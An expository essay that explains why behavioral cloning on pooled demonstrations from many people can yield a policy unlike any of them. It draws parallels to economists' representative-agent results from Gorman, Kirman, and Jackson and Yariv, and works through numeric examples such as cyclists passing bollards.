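# Why imitating many human demonstrators can produce an agent that resembles none of them

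## How the recorded behavior of many people becomes one policy

Behavioral cloning builds an automatic controller from recordings of people doing a task. As a person, called the demonstrator, does the task, a computer logs each situation they face and what they do in it. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the log, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Roboticists train robot arms this way, and developers of language models use a version of it. The recordings usually come from many people, and the policy may behave like none of them.

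The difficulty appeared early. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log a pilot's control actions, and turned the logs into an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reports that three people each flew the same plan 30 times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, make two turns, line up with the runway, descend and land. A flight could yield up to 1,000 control actions, so the 90 flights came to about 90,000 recorded events.

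The researchers built a separate autopilot for each of the three pilots, using only that pilot's flights, because the pilots could fly the same plan in different ways. A pilot can hold a steady altitude with the throttle, since more speed gives more lift, or with constant small movements of the elevators, the surfaces that tip the nose up and down. A controller that copied one pilot's use of the throttle and another's use of the elevators could easily correct twice for the same loss of height. Even for a single pilot, the researchers split the flight into seven stages and fitted four small decision trees (nested if-then rules) per stage, one for each control.

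Later writers have sometimes overstated how much data the study discarded. Paleja and Gombolay (2019), in *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, describe it as learning from a single trajectory and disregarding the remaining data. According to Bain and Sammut, the study divided the data by pilot rather than by flight. Each autopilot still learned from only a third of the data.

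### From recording to deployment

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes behavioral cloning as a foundational technique for large-scale robot control. Collecting demonstrations at that scale takes many operators. In a common arrangement, an operator moves a "leader" arm and the robot copies the motion while a computer stores camera images, joint positions and commands. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes datasets collected this way by many people at many sites, and lists differences in operators' practices among the mismatches that remain when researchers combine the records.

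The learning algorithm receives a table of pairs, each containing a situation *s* and the action *a* that somebody took in it. In the basic method, the table does not record who took each action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the rest of the procedure in three steps: choose a form for the policy, such as a neural network; choose a loss, a number that measures how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones; and adjust the policy to make the loss as small as possible.

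Two losses are the most common, and *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) presents both. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the usual choice is squared error, the average of (π(*s*) − *a*)², where π(*s*) is the single action the policy outputs in situation *s* and *a* is the action the person took. For discrete actions, such as pressing one of several buttons, the usual choice is negative log-likelihood, the average of −log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the policy gives to *a*.

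Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of a cycle path, and half the recorded cyclists steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). A policy that outputs −1 has a squared error of 0 on half the records and 4 on the other half, an average of 2. A policy that outputs 0 has a squared error of 1 on every record. Minimizing squared error therefore leads the policy to output 0, which means riding straight at the bollard. In general, it leads the policy to output the mean of the recorded actions. When those actions form separate clusters, called modes, the mean typically belongs to none of them, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*.

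Log-likelihood on the same records is highest when the policy's probabilities match the recorded frequencies. A policy that gives each side a probability of one half has an average loss of about 0.69, and one that gives left 0.9 and right 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.20. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the best result reproduces the pooled frequencies in each situation. If the policy can express only a single bell curve over steering angles, the best-fitting curve is centered on the mean, and the most likely action is again to steer into the bollard.

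Language models are trained with the second loss. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, treats supervised fine-tuning as behavioral cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the token in the training example.

A trained policy that outputs probabilities still needs a way to pick an action. It can sample one at random in proportion to its probability, take the mean (where a mean makes sense), or take the most likely. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports an experiment in which this choice greatly changed the result. Human pilots flew a simulated craft by pulsing its main engine, which they fired on 42.3% of steps in the successful demonstrations. The cloned policy learned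 this firing rate as a probability. When it sampled its actions, it scored 185.6 on average over 20 test runs. When the same trained network took the most likely action instead, it scored −190.2, because a probability of, say, 0.55 became firing on every step, which no pilot did.

Once the policy runs by itself, its own actions determine what it faces next. A small error can bring it to a situation that no demonstrator ever met, where a larger error is likely. In the classic analysis, if the policy errs at a rate of ε per step, the total error can grow as ε*T*² over *T* steps, so doubling the length of a task may quadruple it. Bain and Sammut found that their clones could fail entirely outside the range of the training flights. This drift happens even with a single, perfectly consistent demonstrator, so it is a separate problem from pooling, but it makes the trouble with pooling worse and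 harder to diagnose.

### Four ways to resemble no demonstrator

The cyclist who rides into the bollard is an example of **mode averaging**, in which the policy produces an action that falls between the modes and that no demonstrator would take. This is the easiest failure to spot, because a single action reveals it.

A run is one complete sequence of situations and actions. In an **inconsistent run**, every step is one that a human demonstrator might take, but no single demonstrator would produce the whole sequence. Suppose two cooks make the same soup, and one salts it at the start while the other salts it at the end. An apprentice who copies one or the other at random at each step will sometimes salt the soup twice and sometimes not at all, even though each step matches what a competent cook did at that point. The apprentice could avoid this by seeing whether the soup had been salted,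 or by remembering. Park and Levine hypothesize that human demonstrations are strongly correlated over time, meaning that what people do next depends on what they did earlier as well as on the present situation. If so, a policy that receives only the present situation lacks information about earlier actions that every demonstrator had.

**Mode collapse** means that the policy keeps only one, or a few, of the modes in the data. This looks harmless within one situation, because the surviving action is one a real person took, but the policy's actions across several situations may form a combination that no demonstrator shows. Suppose Ana drinks coffee, cycles to work and eats lunch early. Ben drinks coffee, takes the bus and eats late. Chloe drinks tea, cycles and eats late. Someone who copies the majority on each habit drinks coffee, cycles and eats late, which none of the three does. An observer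 therefore has to watch the policy in several situations to notice the problem.

The remaining outcome is **performance above every demonstrator**, which most engineers would welcome. Suppose three friends try to recall a phone number, and each gets a different digit wrong. Taking the majority digit at each position recovers the correct number, which none of them had. The same operation produced the composite of Ana, Ben and Chloe. It helps with the phone number because there is one right answer and the friends' mistakes are scattered. It had nothing to correct in Ana, Ben and Chloe's habits, because those were not mistakes.

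The flight study found a similar but more modest effect. Bain and Sammut report that flight logs are full of spurious actions and of corrections after lapses of attention, and that the learning program appeared to prune these away, leaving rules that produced very smooth flight. They call this the "clean-up effect". Their claim is about smoothness, and each clone was based on a single pilot, so the program removed that pilot's own inconsistency.

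### Differences between people, within a person, and in skill

So the label "differences in the data" covers several things, and which of them is present decides which outcome to expect.

Differences between people persist. A pilot who holds altitude with the throttle will probably do so again tomorrow, and someone who knew which pilot was flying could predict it. Behavior also varies within one person, so the same pilot may act differently in the same situation on two occasions. Some of this variation is noise. *Behavioral Denoising* (2026) analyzes controllers that combine stored actions by weighted averaging and shows why noise is the benign case. If the deviations are independent, with mean zero and variance *s*², an equally weighted average of *n* records has a noise variance of only *s*²/*n*, so averaging is the right thing to do. If the records instead contain two ways of acting, the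 average lies between them and matches neither, and adding more records in the same proportions will not move it.

One person's behavior can also vary because of real choices, however. A cyclist may pass the bollard on the left on Monday and on the right on Tuesday, and a regression on that cyclist's rides alone will still average the two into a path toward the bollard. Datres and colleagues list three reasons why one observation may have several valid actions: experts have different styles, some options are equally good, or the choice depends on something missing from the observation. Only the first depends on who the demonstrator is. A driver's destination is an example of the third. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of cloned driving, notes that giving the policy a command such as "turn left" as an extra input resolves ambiguity about the route, but that this requires command labels and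 leaves unlabeled choices ambiguous.

Differences in skill have a direction. One way of acting is better than the other, and a sensible learner should prefer it. Much work on varied demonstrators treats all their differences like this. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models each demonstrator as a blend of the same optimal behavior and the same suboptimal behavior, in proportions that depend on the person's expertise. On that assumption there is a single right target, and the only problem is to find it under the errors. The assumption is convenient, and it does not sit well with two pilots who both land the plane. (Nor is the line always sharp. Bain and Sammut call the throttle the preferred way to hold altitude, so even their example of style has a little skill in it.)

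*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that differences in skill don't fully explain why mixing demonstrators can hurt a policy. The study used robomimic, a public set of robot tasks with recordings from remote operators, who were labeled "better", "okay" or "worse" by experience. In the simulated task of placing a square nut on a rod, it compared policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one "better" operator with policies trained on 40 drawn equally from both "better" operators. The single-operator policies had about 1.8 times the odds of success of the pooled ones (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.7). The pooled policies did worse than the midpoint between the two operators' separate results, which is near where they should have landed if the operators had differed only in skill.

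The robot failed more often when demonstrations from experienced operators replaced half of those from inexperienced ones. With 100 demonstrations and a generous time limit, policies trained only on the "worse" operators succeeded in 52% of test runs, while policies trained on half "worse" and half "better" succeeded in 47%. These results come from one simulated task and four people, and success rates don't show what the policies trained on mixed data did wrong when they failed. Conflict between the operators' ways of acting is a natural explanation, but it has not been established as the cause.

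Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this problem. Some blame the policy's model of actions, and argue that a policy able to represent several modes at once will not average them. Others, including Paleja and Gombolay, who object to the usual practice of reasoning about "the average human", argue that the policy should receive an extra input representing the demonstrator or the demonstrator's style. A third view, closer to what Sammut and colleagues did in 1992, is that only demonstrations with compatible ways of acting should be pooled for training. Still others welcome the composite, because a policy built from many people can shed their individual errors and do better than any of them.

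## When economists can treat a crowd as one person

Economists faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained an agent on human demonstrations. A country's total spending comes from millions of households, and a model that follows each of them is hard to solve. Many models therefore use a single imaginary household, the **representative agent**, whose choices stand for those of the whole population. The idea dates back at least to Francis Edgeworth's "representative particular" of 1881. It became standard after Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships between economic totals can break down under a new economic policy, because people change their behavior in response. Economists concluded that they should derive the totals from individual decisions.

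Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, says economists also treat a crowd as one person because they want a model with one stable equilibrium, so that they can compare the economy before and after a change. A single textbook consumer guarantees such an equilibrium, but a population of them does not.

A cloned policy is also a single decision rule that stands for many people. The economic results give exact conditions under which such a stand-in exists and show what goes wrong when it doesn't.

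### Gorman's condition

In 1953 William Gorman asked when total demand depends only on prices and total income, however people divide that income among themselves. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, write the requirement as

D(p, y₁ + … + yₙ) = D₁(p, y₁) + … + Dₙ(p, yₙ)

where p is the list of prices, yᵢ is person i's income, Dᵢ is what that person buys, and D is the demand of the representative. The equation must hold for every division of income. Gorman showed that this requires each person's purchases of each good to follow a straight line in income, with the same slope for everyone:

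Dᵢ(p, y) = αᵢ(p) + β(p)·y

The starting amount αᵢ can differ between people, but the response β to an extra unit of income must be the same for everyone. The total across people is then the sum of the αᵢ plus β times total income, so it doesn't depend on how income is divided.

Suppose one household spends 100 plus 20% of its income on food, and another spends 300 plus 20%. With incomes of 2,000 and 3,000, they spend 500 and 900, a total of 1,400. If 500 of income moves from the second household to the first, they spend 600 and 800, which is still 1,400. But if the second household spends 300 plus 40% of its income, the total is 2,000 before the transfer and 1,900 after it. Total income is 5,000 both times, so a single household with an income of 5,000 could not match the pair's spending in both cases.

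According to Jackson and Yariv, the condition essentially allows only two cases. In one, everyone has the same tastes, and a person with twice the income buys twice as much of everything (economists call such tastes homothetic). In the other, all extra income goes to a single good.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, write that Gorman's representative "almost never exists", but they also describe a way out. If tastes are homothetic, they can differ between people and an aggregate consumer still exists, as long as that consumer's tastes can depend on how income is divided. Let Eᵢ(p) be the least money person i needs to reach a fixed level of well-being at prices p, and let sᵢ be that person's share of total income. The aggregate consumer's E then satisfies

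ln E(p) = s₁ ln E₁(p) + … + sₙ ln Eₙ(p)

If one household always spends 20% of its income on food and another with the same income always spends 60%, together they behave like a household that spends 40%, which neither of them does. If the first household's share of their total income rises to three quarters, the figure drops to 30%, although neither household has changed its habits. In behavioral cloning, each demonstrator's share of the records affects the agent in a similar way.

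The aggregate may also be a different kind of consumer from its members. Suppose two people treat tea and coffee as interchangeable, but one values a cup of coffee at one cup of tea and the other values it at two. When coffee costs one and a half times as much as tea, the first person buys only tea and the second only coffee, so together they buy both. A single person who treated the drinks as interchangeable would buy both only at one exact price ratio. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that combining such all-or-nothing consumers can produce any homothetic tastes in which two goods substitute for each other, including tastes that make demand shift gradually as prices change.

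### Consistent people with an inconsistent total

Without homothetic tastes, the crowd's total purchases may not look like the choices of any rational person. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys basket X when they could have afforded basket Y, they should not later buy Y when they could have afforded X.

Suppose Dev and Elif share a kitchen and each have 12 to spend on fruit every week. Dev buys six apples first and spends the rest on pears, while Elif buys six pears first and spends the rest on apples.

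| | Prices | Dev buys | Elif buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | apples 1, pears 2 | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 pears | 6 apples, 9 pears |
| Week 2 | apples 2, pears 1 | 6 apples | 3 apples, 6 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears |

Each of them is consistent. In week 2 Dev can no longer afford the week 1 basket, which would now cost 15, and in week 1 Elif could not have afforded the basket she buys in week 2. But the household's combined purchases are inconsistent. In week 1 it spends 24 on six apples and nine pears, when nine apples and six pears would have cost only 21. In week 2 it spends 24 on nine apples and six pears, when the earlier basket would have cost 21. It has reversed its choice, and in both weeks it bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive.

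In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied economies in which people trade goods they already own. They looked at excess demand, the amount people want minus the amount they already have. As Kirman explains, only three properties of an individual's excess demand are sure to survive in the total: it is continuous, its value at market prices sums to zero, and it depends only on relative prices. Debreu proved that for any function with these properties, some population of textbook consumers has a total excess demand that matches it at all prices above some small minimum, so the total need not satisfy the weak axiom.

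In 1986 Kirman and Koch showed that the problem remains even when people are nearly alike. If everyone has identical tastes and almost the same income, total excess demand can still take any form with those three properties. Only exactly equal incomes rule this out.

Mantel found that homothetic tastes do not help either, which appears to contradict Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, but they hold incomes fixed. In Mantel's economy, people earn money by selling what they own, so every price change also redistributes income. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev report a common view among economists that these income shifts contribute more to the negative results than differences in tastes do.

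### Kirman's four objections

Kirman wanted to give the representative agent "a decent burial" and offered four reasons. The first, just described, is that even when every individual is rational, their combined behavior need not resemble that of a rational individual.

Kirman's second objection applies even when a representative fits existing behavior perfectly. A policy change may affect people differently, so a representative who fitted the population before the change may not fit it afterward. He cites Kupiec and Sharpe's model of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The limit constrains only some investors. An economist could construct one representative investor for the period before the rule and another for the period after, but the two would differ, and using the first to predict the rule's effect would give the wrong answer. The same problem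 arises with the households with unequal food budgets, where a representative fitted before the transfer would predict no change in food spending.

The third objection is that the representative may make exactly the choices that the population makes in total, at every price and income, and still prefer one of two outcomes when everyone it represents prefers the other. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. Gorman had made a similar point in 1976, remarking that the representative may be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable" (quoted in Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, *Aggregation without the aggravation?*, 2012).

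In a constructed example from Jerison (1997), *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, the price of one good doubles for two people with equal incomes. Each person needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but the representative consumer needs only about 12% more. If everyone's income rose by 50% when the price doubled, the representative consumer would be better off, but both people would be worse off.

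This can happen because economists infer the representative's preferences entirely from total purchases. In Jerison's construction, both people buy much less of the good as soon as they become worse off than they were originally. From the total alone, the good seems to matter little to them, so the higher price seems to do little harm.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Jerison thought banishing representative consumers because of it "would be going too far". In his 1984 example, a payment of under 0.5% of total income removes the disagreement. The 56% gap in the later example (1.75 divided by 1.12) depends on unusual tastes, including a good that people buy more of when its price rises. When he used representatives like those common in macroeconomics, the gaps in his examples were below 3.4%.

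Kirman's last objection is that when economists use a representative agent to test a theory of behavior on national totals, they also test the assumption that one person can stand for everyone. If the test fails, they cannot tell whether the theory or the assumption was wrong. For example, one theory holds that people adjust their spending to their expected long-run income. Total spending in the United States responded less to changes in income than a single consumer following the theory should have. Richard Clarida then built a model in which everyone followed the theory and people differed only in age, and its total spending was about as smooth as in reality, so the mismatch may have come from treating the population as one person. Anyone who inspects a policy trained on pooled data faces the same ambiguity, because strange behavior in the policy may not match the behavior of any demonstrator.

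### A representative of the same kind

Gorman asked for a representative who works under every division of income, which is more than many models need. Jackson and Yariv ask for something that looks much easier. They suppose that everyone's preferences have the same general form V(x; a), where x is what the person receives and a is a personal trait such as aversion to risk. They then ask whether some value ā of the trait describes a person who can stand for the group. When people receive separate amounts xᵢ and have weights λᵢ that sum to one, the requirement is

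λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā)

for all possible amounts. Their theorem is that such a representative exists only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), where c is the same for everyone.

A transfer between two people with equal weight shows why. Moving one unit from the first to the second leaves the average amount unchanged, so the right-hand side stays the same and the left-hand side must too. The second person's well-being must therefore rise by exactly as much as the first's falls, whatever each had to begin with. This is possible only if an extra unit is worth the same to everyone at every level. The trait a then only adds a constant to a person's well-being, so in effect the group can have a representative of this kind only if its members' differences never affect their choices.

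When everyone receives the same x, as with a public park, the condition is looser. V must have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x), so everyone's preferences combine the same two functions and the trait changes only the weight on one of them. This condition still excludes nearly all the forms economists commonly use.

One of these is V(x; a) = (x¹⁻ᵃ − 1)/(1 − a), where a is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Roughly speaking, a higher coefficient means that a person would give up more to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of x, and for any one person the coefficient is the same at every x. Jackson and Yariv show that a group sharing a reward x has a combined coefficient of

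(λ₁a₁x⁻ᵃ¹ + … + λₙaₙx⁻ᵃⁿ) / (λ₁x⁻ᵃ¹ + … + λₙx⁻ᵃⁿ)

For two people with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 and equal weight, their combined coefficient is 0.5 at x = 1, about 0.24 at x = 100, and about 0.76 at x = 0.01. When the reward is large, a little more of it hardly matters to the more cautious person, so the bolder person's preferences dominate, while the cautious person's dominate when it is small. Averaging the two coefficients would therefore describe the pair correctly only at x = 1.

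The group in this example can still have well-behaved preferences, because adding up risk-averse preferences gives risk-averse preferences. But the group's coefficient of risk aversion is not constant, as each member's is, so a model that allows only constant coefficients cannot describe the group.

### A patient person and an impatient one

Combining people can also produce a new inconsistency over time. A discount factor is the value a person puts today on a unit of well-being one period from now. Someone with a factor of 0.9 values a unit two periods away at 0.9², or 0.81. Because the value falls by the same proportion each period, the trade-off between two dates depends only on the gap between them, which keeps the person's plans consistent.

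Two people with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, weighted equally, have an average factor of 0.70 for one period. For two periods the average is (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53, whereas a single person with a factor of 0.70 would have 0.49. If the pair can choose between 10 units now and 14 next period, the later reward is worth 14 × 0.70 = 9.8, so they take the 10. If both rewards are moved one period further away, the 10 units are worth 7.0 and the 14 are worth 7.42, so they plan to wait. When the time comes, however, they face the original choice and take the 10. Neither person would reverse like this alone, because the impatient one always takes the 10 and the patient one always waits.

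In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a draft of an article they published in 2015, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider a group whose members have different discount factors and share a stream of benefits. They prove that any method of combining the members' preferences that respects unanimous agreement must either follow one member alone or be inconsistent over time. If the method takes a weighted sum, the group is biased toward the present and seems more patient about choices further in the future. A researcher who fits one decision-maker to the average behavior of such a population may therefore find a bias toward the present that no member has. Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which participants chose payments for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias toward the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

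Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's theorem depends on an extra assumption, that the group ranks future benefits in the same way at every date. Without this assumption, a group can stick to its plans by changing how much weight each member gets. Each period, it has to multiply each member's weight by their discount factor and rescale the weights to sum to one. In the example, equal weights become about 0.36 for the impatient person and 0.64 for the patient one after one period. The later reward is then worth 14 × 0.757 = 10.6, so the pair wait as planned. The group's choice then depends on how long ago it made the plan as well as on its current options. A policy whose only input is the present situation would not have information about when the plan was made.

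### How many representatives a real population needs

The theorems don't establish whether real people come close enough to the conditions. *Gorman revisited* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2013) tested this on a Spanish survey that recorded what 342 households bought in each of five quarters, across 15 categories such as food, petrol and restaurant meals. All were couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labor force, which removed some obvious differences between households.

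The researchers used linear programming, rather than fitting demand curves, to check whether any set of well-behaved preferences could have produced exactly the recorded purchases. Tested individually, 326 of the 342 households passed. The researchers also proved that, with the price changes in these data, every household that passes can be described by Gorman's straight lines. The only remaining question was whether the households could share a slope, which in the test means that an extra unit of income has to be worth the same to all of them in a given quarter.

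The 326 households together failed the test. The researchers then sorted them by age, schooling, household size and number of children. Of the 52 resulting groups, 34 contained more than one household, and all 34 failed, including the groups of two. Finally, the researchers ignored these characteristics and used an algorithm to look for the smallest number of groups that would pass. That number was between 90 and 103, an average of fewer than four households per group. The largest group they found had 19 households.

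These numbers count the representatives needed for an exact test, in which a slightly misreported purchase could split a group. They do not show that Spain has about a hundred kinds of household, and estimating lasting latent types takes different methods. The failure of the demographic groups is more informative, because it shows that the usual background variables did not capture whatever made these households respond differently to income.

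### The case for the average

Variety among people can also make it easier to treat a crowd as one person. Kirman himself describes a case in which each person abruptly switches from one product to another at some price. Total demand jumps if everyone switches at the same price, but changes smoothly if people switch at different prices. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which tastes are so widely spread that total demand is well behaved even if individuals do not maximize anything and merely stay within their budgets. In the limit, as tastes spread ever more widely, the total matches the choices of a single textbook consumer, although Kirman notes that this consumer does not meaningfully represent the people whose choices make up the total.

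The best-known defense of the average comes from a 1998 model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. Its households face risks to their income that they cannot insure against, along with good and bad times for the whole economy, and they save by accumulating capital. To decide how much to save, they need to forecast future prices, which depend on how wealth is distributed across the entire population. Krusell and Smith found that the average was almost enough. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets it out, the forecasting rule is

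ln(next period's capital) = A + B · ln(average capital now)

where A and B depend on whether times are good or bad. The rule achieves an R² above 0.9999, which means that it accounts for more than 99.99% of the variation in the quantity it forecasts. Economists call this **approximate aggregation**.

Preston and Roca (2006) explain why it works. They solved a model of this type with an approximation that shows each household's decision rule directly, and found that saving is almost linear in the household's own capital. If every household saves nearly the same fraction of an extra unit of capital, moving capital between them hardly changes total saving. This is Gorman's condition again, with capital in place of income. Households close to the borrowing limit depart most from the straight line, but they own too little capital to change the total much.

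So the result depends on the near-linear rules and on which total the economist wants to predict. Even in the Krusell–Smith economy, *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) finds that the distribution of wealth has a non-trivial effect. The same productivity can go with different total consumption, depending on how past events distributed wealth. Outside the model, poorer households tend to spend a larger fraction of a one-off payment. If a poor household would spend half of an extra 1,000 and a rich one a tenth, total spending rises by 500 or by 100, depending on which household receives the money.

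*The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) questions whether people forecast prices the way households in the model do, by first forecasting average wealth. The paper conjectures that this rule would not match the empirical evidence.

Even where approximate aggregation holds, it guarantees less than a cloned policy needs. Krusell and Smith wanted to forecast totals, which doesn't require any household in their model to behave like the average one. Similarly, cyclists who swerve left or right around a bollard may steer straight ahead on average. A traffic planner can safely use that average to predict how many will reach the other side, but a policy trained to output it would steer into the bollard.

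## What an exact copy of pooled behavior does

A cloned policy may behave strangely because its training data mix different people's records, because it had too little data, or because it fitted the data badly. To isolate the effect of mixing, suppose that the data are unlimited and the fit is perfect. Suppose also that the policy is trained with negative log-likelihood as its loss and is **memoryless**, meaning that it receives the present situation but not the earlier steps of the run.

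### The pooled policy

Let wᵢ be the share of runs that demonstrator i contributes, dᵢ(s) the average number of times i meets situation s in a run, and πᵢ(a|s) the probability that i then takes action a. Demonstrator i adds records of action a in situation s in proportion to wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s). The best-fitting policy gives each action its share of all the records in that situation, so the clone is

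π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s)

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) uses this formula to replace a "mixed policy" with a single memoryless one. A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end, and its records look just like pooled data. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) writes the clone as an average of the demonstrators' policies, weighting each person's policy by the probability that a record from situation s is theirs.

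These weights change with the situation. Suppose a careful driver and a careless one record equal numbers of trips, so that the clone gives each half the weight on the open road. In every 100 trips, the careful driver drifts onto the gravel verge once and brakes gently, while the careless driver drifts onto it 20 times and swerves back every time. The careless driver therefore accounts for 20 of the 21 recorded visits to the verge, and the clone swerves there with probability 20/21, or about 95%.

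*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats the driver's identity, which is missing from the records, as a hidden common cause. Who is driving affects both whether the car is on the verge and what happens next, and a policy fitted to the records reflects both effects. A developer could remove the first effect by weighting the drivers equally in every situation, and the clone would then swerve half the time. But it would no longer swerve as often as the two drivers do on average, and matching such averages is the pooled formula's most useful property.

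### Why the clone earns the average

Suppose the clone starts its runs where the demonstrators start theirs. In each starting situation, it takes each action as often as the pool does. If the next situation depends only on the present one and the action, the clone also reaches each possible second situation as often as the pool does. The same reasoning applies to every later step. *Markovian Policy* (Mansour, 1999) uses this argument to prove the result for a policy that can depend on the step number.

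Syed and colleagues prove a version for runs with no fixed end, in which each step counts a little less than the one before. Their proof uses the fact that the number of visits to a situation must equal the number of runs that start there plus the discounted number of arrivals. Each demonstrator's visit counts satisfy these equations, and because the equations are linear, a weighted average of the counts does too. For any solution, dividing each action's count by the total for its situation gives a memoryless policy that produces those counts. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) credits the one-to-one match between policies and visit frequencies to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes, which contains the underlying theory.

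Because the frequencies match, the clone earns the same average total reward as the pool. If taking action a in situation s is worth r(s, a), the average total for a run is the sum of r(s, a) times the average number of times each pair occurs, and those averages are the same for both. If one demonstrator averages 90 points, the other averages 50, and each contributes half the runs, the clone averages 70. Task completion can be treated as a reward in the same way, provided that the final situation shows whether the task is complete.

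The demonstrators don't have to be memoryless. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that a memoryless policy can match the frequencies of any policy that uses memory, as long as those frequencies are finite, and extends the result to a dataset produced by several policies.

An exact copy of pooled behavior is the closest thing in imitation learning to exact aggregation in economics. It requires much less than Gorman's condition, since the demonstrators can differ in any way. Gorman wanted the same representative to work for every division of income, whereas the clone only has to represent the demonstrators in the proportions found in the data. If those proportions change, the developer has to fit a new clone.

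An exact clone therefore cannot do worse than the average of its sources. Guo and colleagues trained robot policies on pooled data from two experienced operators, and these policies did worse than the average of those trained on each operator alone, so at least one of the assumptions behind that bound must have failed.

### The conditions

The formula works only if the policy sees everything that affects what happens next and what the outcome is worth. Of the two cooks, one salts the soup at the start and the other at the end. An apprentice who can taste the soup will salt it correctly, because every record of unsalted soup near the end comes from the second cook, who salts it, and every record of salted soup comes from the first, who leaves it alone. An apprentice who cannot taste it salts with probability one half at each point. This averages one salting per soup, as with the cooks, but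 a quarter of the soups get no salt and another quarter get twice as much as they should.

Pooling can also happen over time, with a single demonstrator. In an example adapted from Laroche and colleagues, a person always knocks on a door three times and then waits, so three quarters of the recorded actions are knocks. A policy with no record of its previous knocks will therefore knock with probability 3/4 each time. It averages three knocks before waiting, but it makes none in a quarter of its runs and exactly three in only about 11%. Even that average requires letting each run continue until the policy waits. If every run stops after four actions, which is all the person needs, the policy averages only about two knocks.

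Zhan and colleagues produced a much larger gap on purpose. In their experiment, an agent lost one point for every step it took to reach the corner of a 10 × 10 grid, up to a limit of 100 steps. They trained pairs of "experts" to reach the corner reasonably quickly while making each pair's clone as slow as possible. The pairs scored −16.2 on average and their clones −44.3. When they cloned ordinary pairs, each clone's score was within 0.1 of its pair's.

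The time limit probably explains the gap. From some squares next to the corner, the experts stood still until the 100 steps ran out, and the clones weren't given the step number. An exact clone that also received the step number would necessarily have matched the pair's score. Neither scarce data nor a poor view explains the gap, because the clones learned from a million recorded steps and could see their exact position.

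The policy also has to sample its actions. Mansour notes in *The Return Function* that the result fails for policies that always take the same action in a given situation, because a single policy needs randomness to represent all the different histories that lead there. Sampling can make a large difference, as it did for the simulated craft whose score collapsed when it took its most likely action.

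Finally, the clone has to start from the same mix of situations as the demonstrators. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* stress that a memoryless policy that matches the average from one starting mix may not match it from another. This can happen even if the clone meets only familiar situations, because a new starting mix changes how often it meets each one. A real clone, unlike an exact one, also reaches situations the demonstrators never did. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that matching frequencies fixes a policy's behavior only in situations the demonstrators reached.

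### Ten bollards in a row

Even when all these conditions hold, the clone can behave unlike any of the demonstrators. Suppose the cycle path now has ten bollards, far enough apart for riders to return to the middle before each one. Half the runs come from a cyclist who always passes on the left, and half from one who always passes on the right. Both cyclists are in the same position just before each bollard, so the clone picks a side at random each time. It passes all ten on the left with probability (1/2)¹⁰, and all ten on the right with the same probability, so it matches one of the cyclists for the whole path with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. For T bollards, the probability is 2¹⁻ᵀ.

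The clone and the pool both pass five bollards on the left on average. But in about 66% of its runs the clone passes four, five or six on the left, which neither cyclist ever does. Even if some passes take more effort than others, the clone uses as much energy on average as the cyclists, because effort adds up over steps. If a judge gives a prize for keeping to one side throughout, the cyclists win it every time and the clone wins it on average once in 512 runs. That prize depends on the whole run, so the result about average reward doesn't apply to it.

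Laroche and colleagues make the same distinction between how often each step occurs and how likely each whole run is. They also prove that a memoryless clone can produce any run its sources can. Pooling adds new runs, made by joining parts of different people's runs at situations they share. The two cyclists share the middle of the path between bollards. Once the clone is left of the middle, every record from its position comes from the left-hand cyclist, so it continues left and passes the bollard safely.

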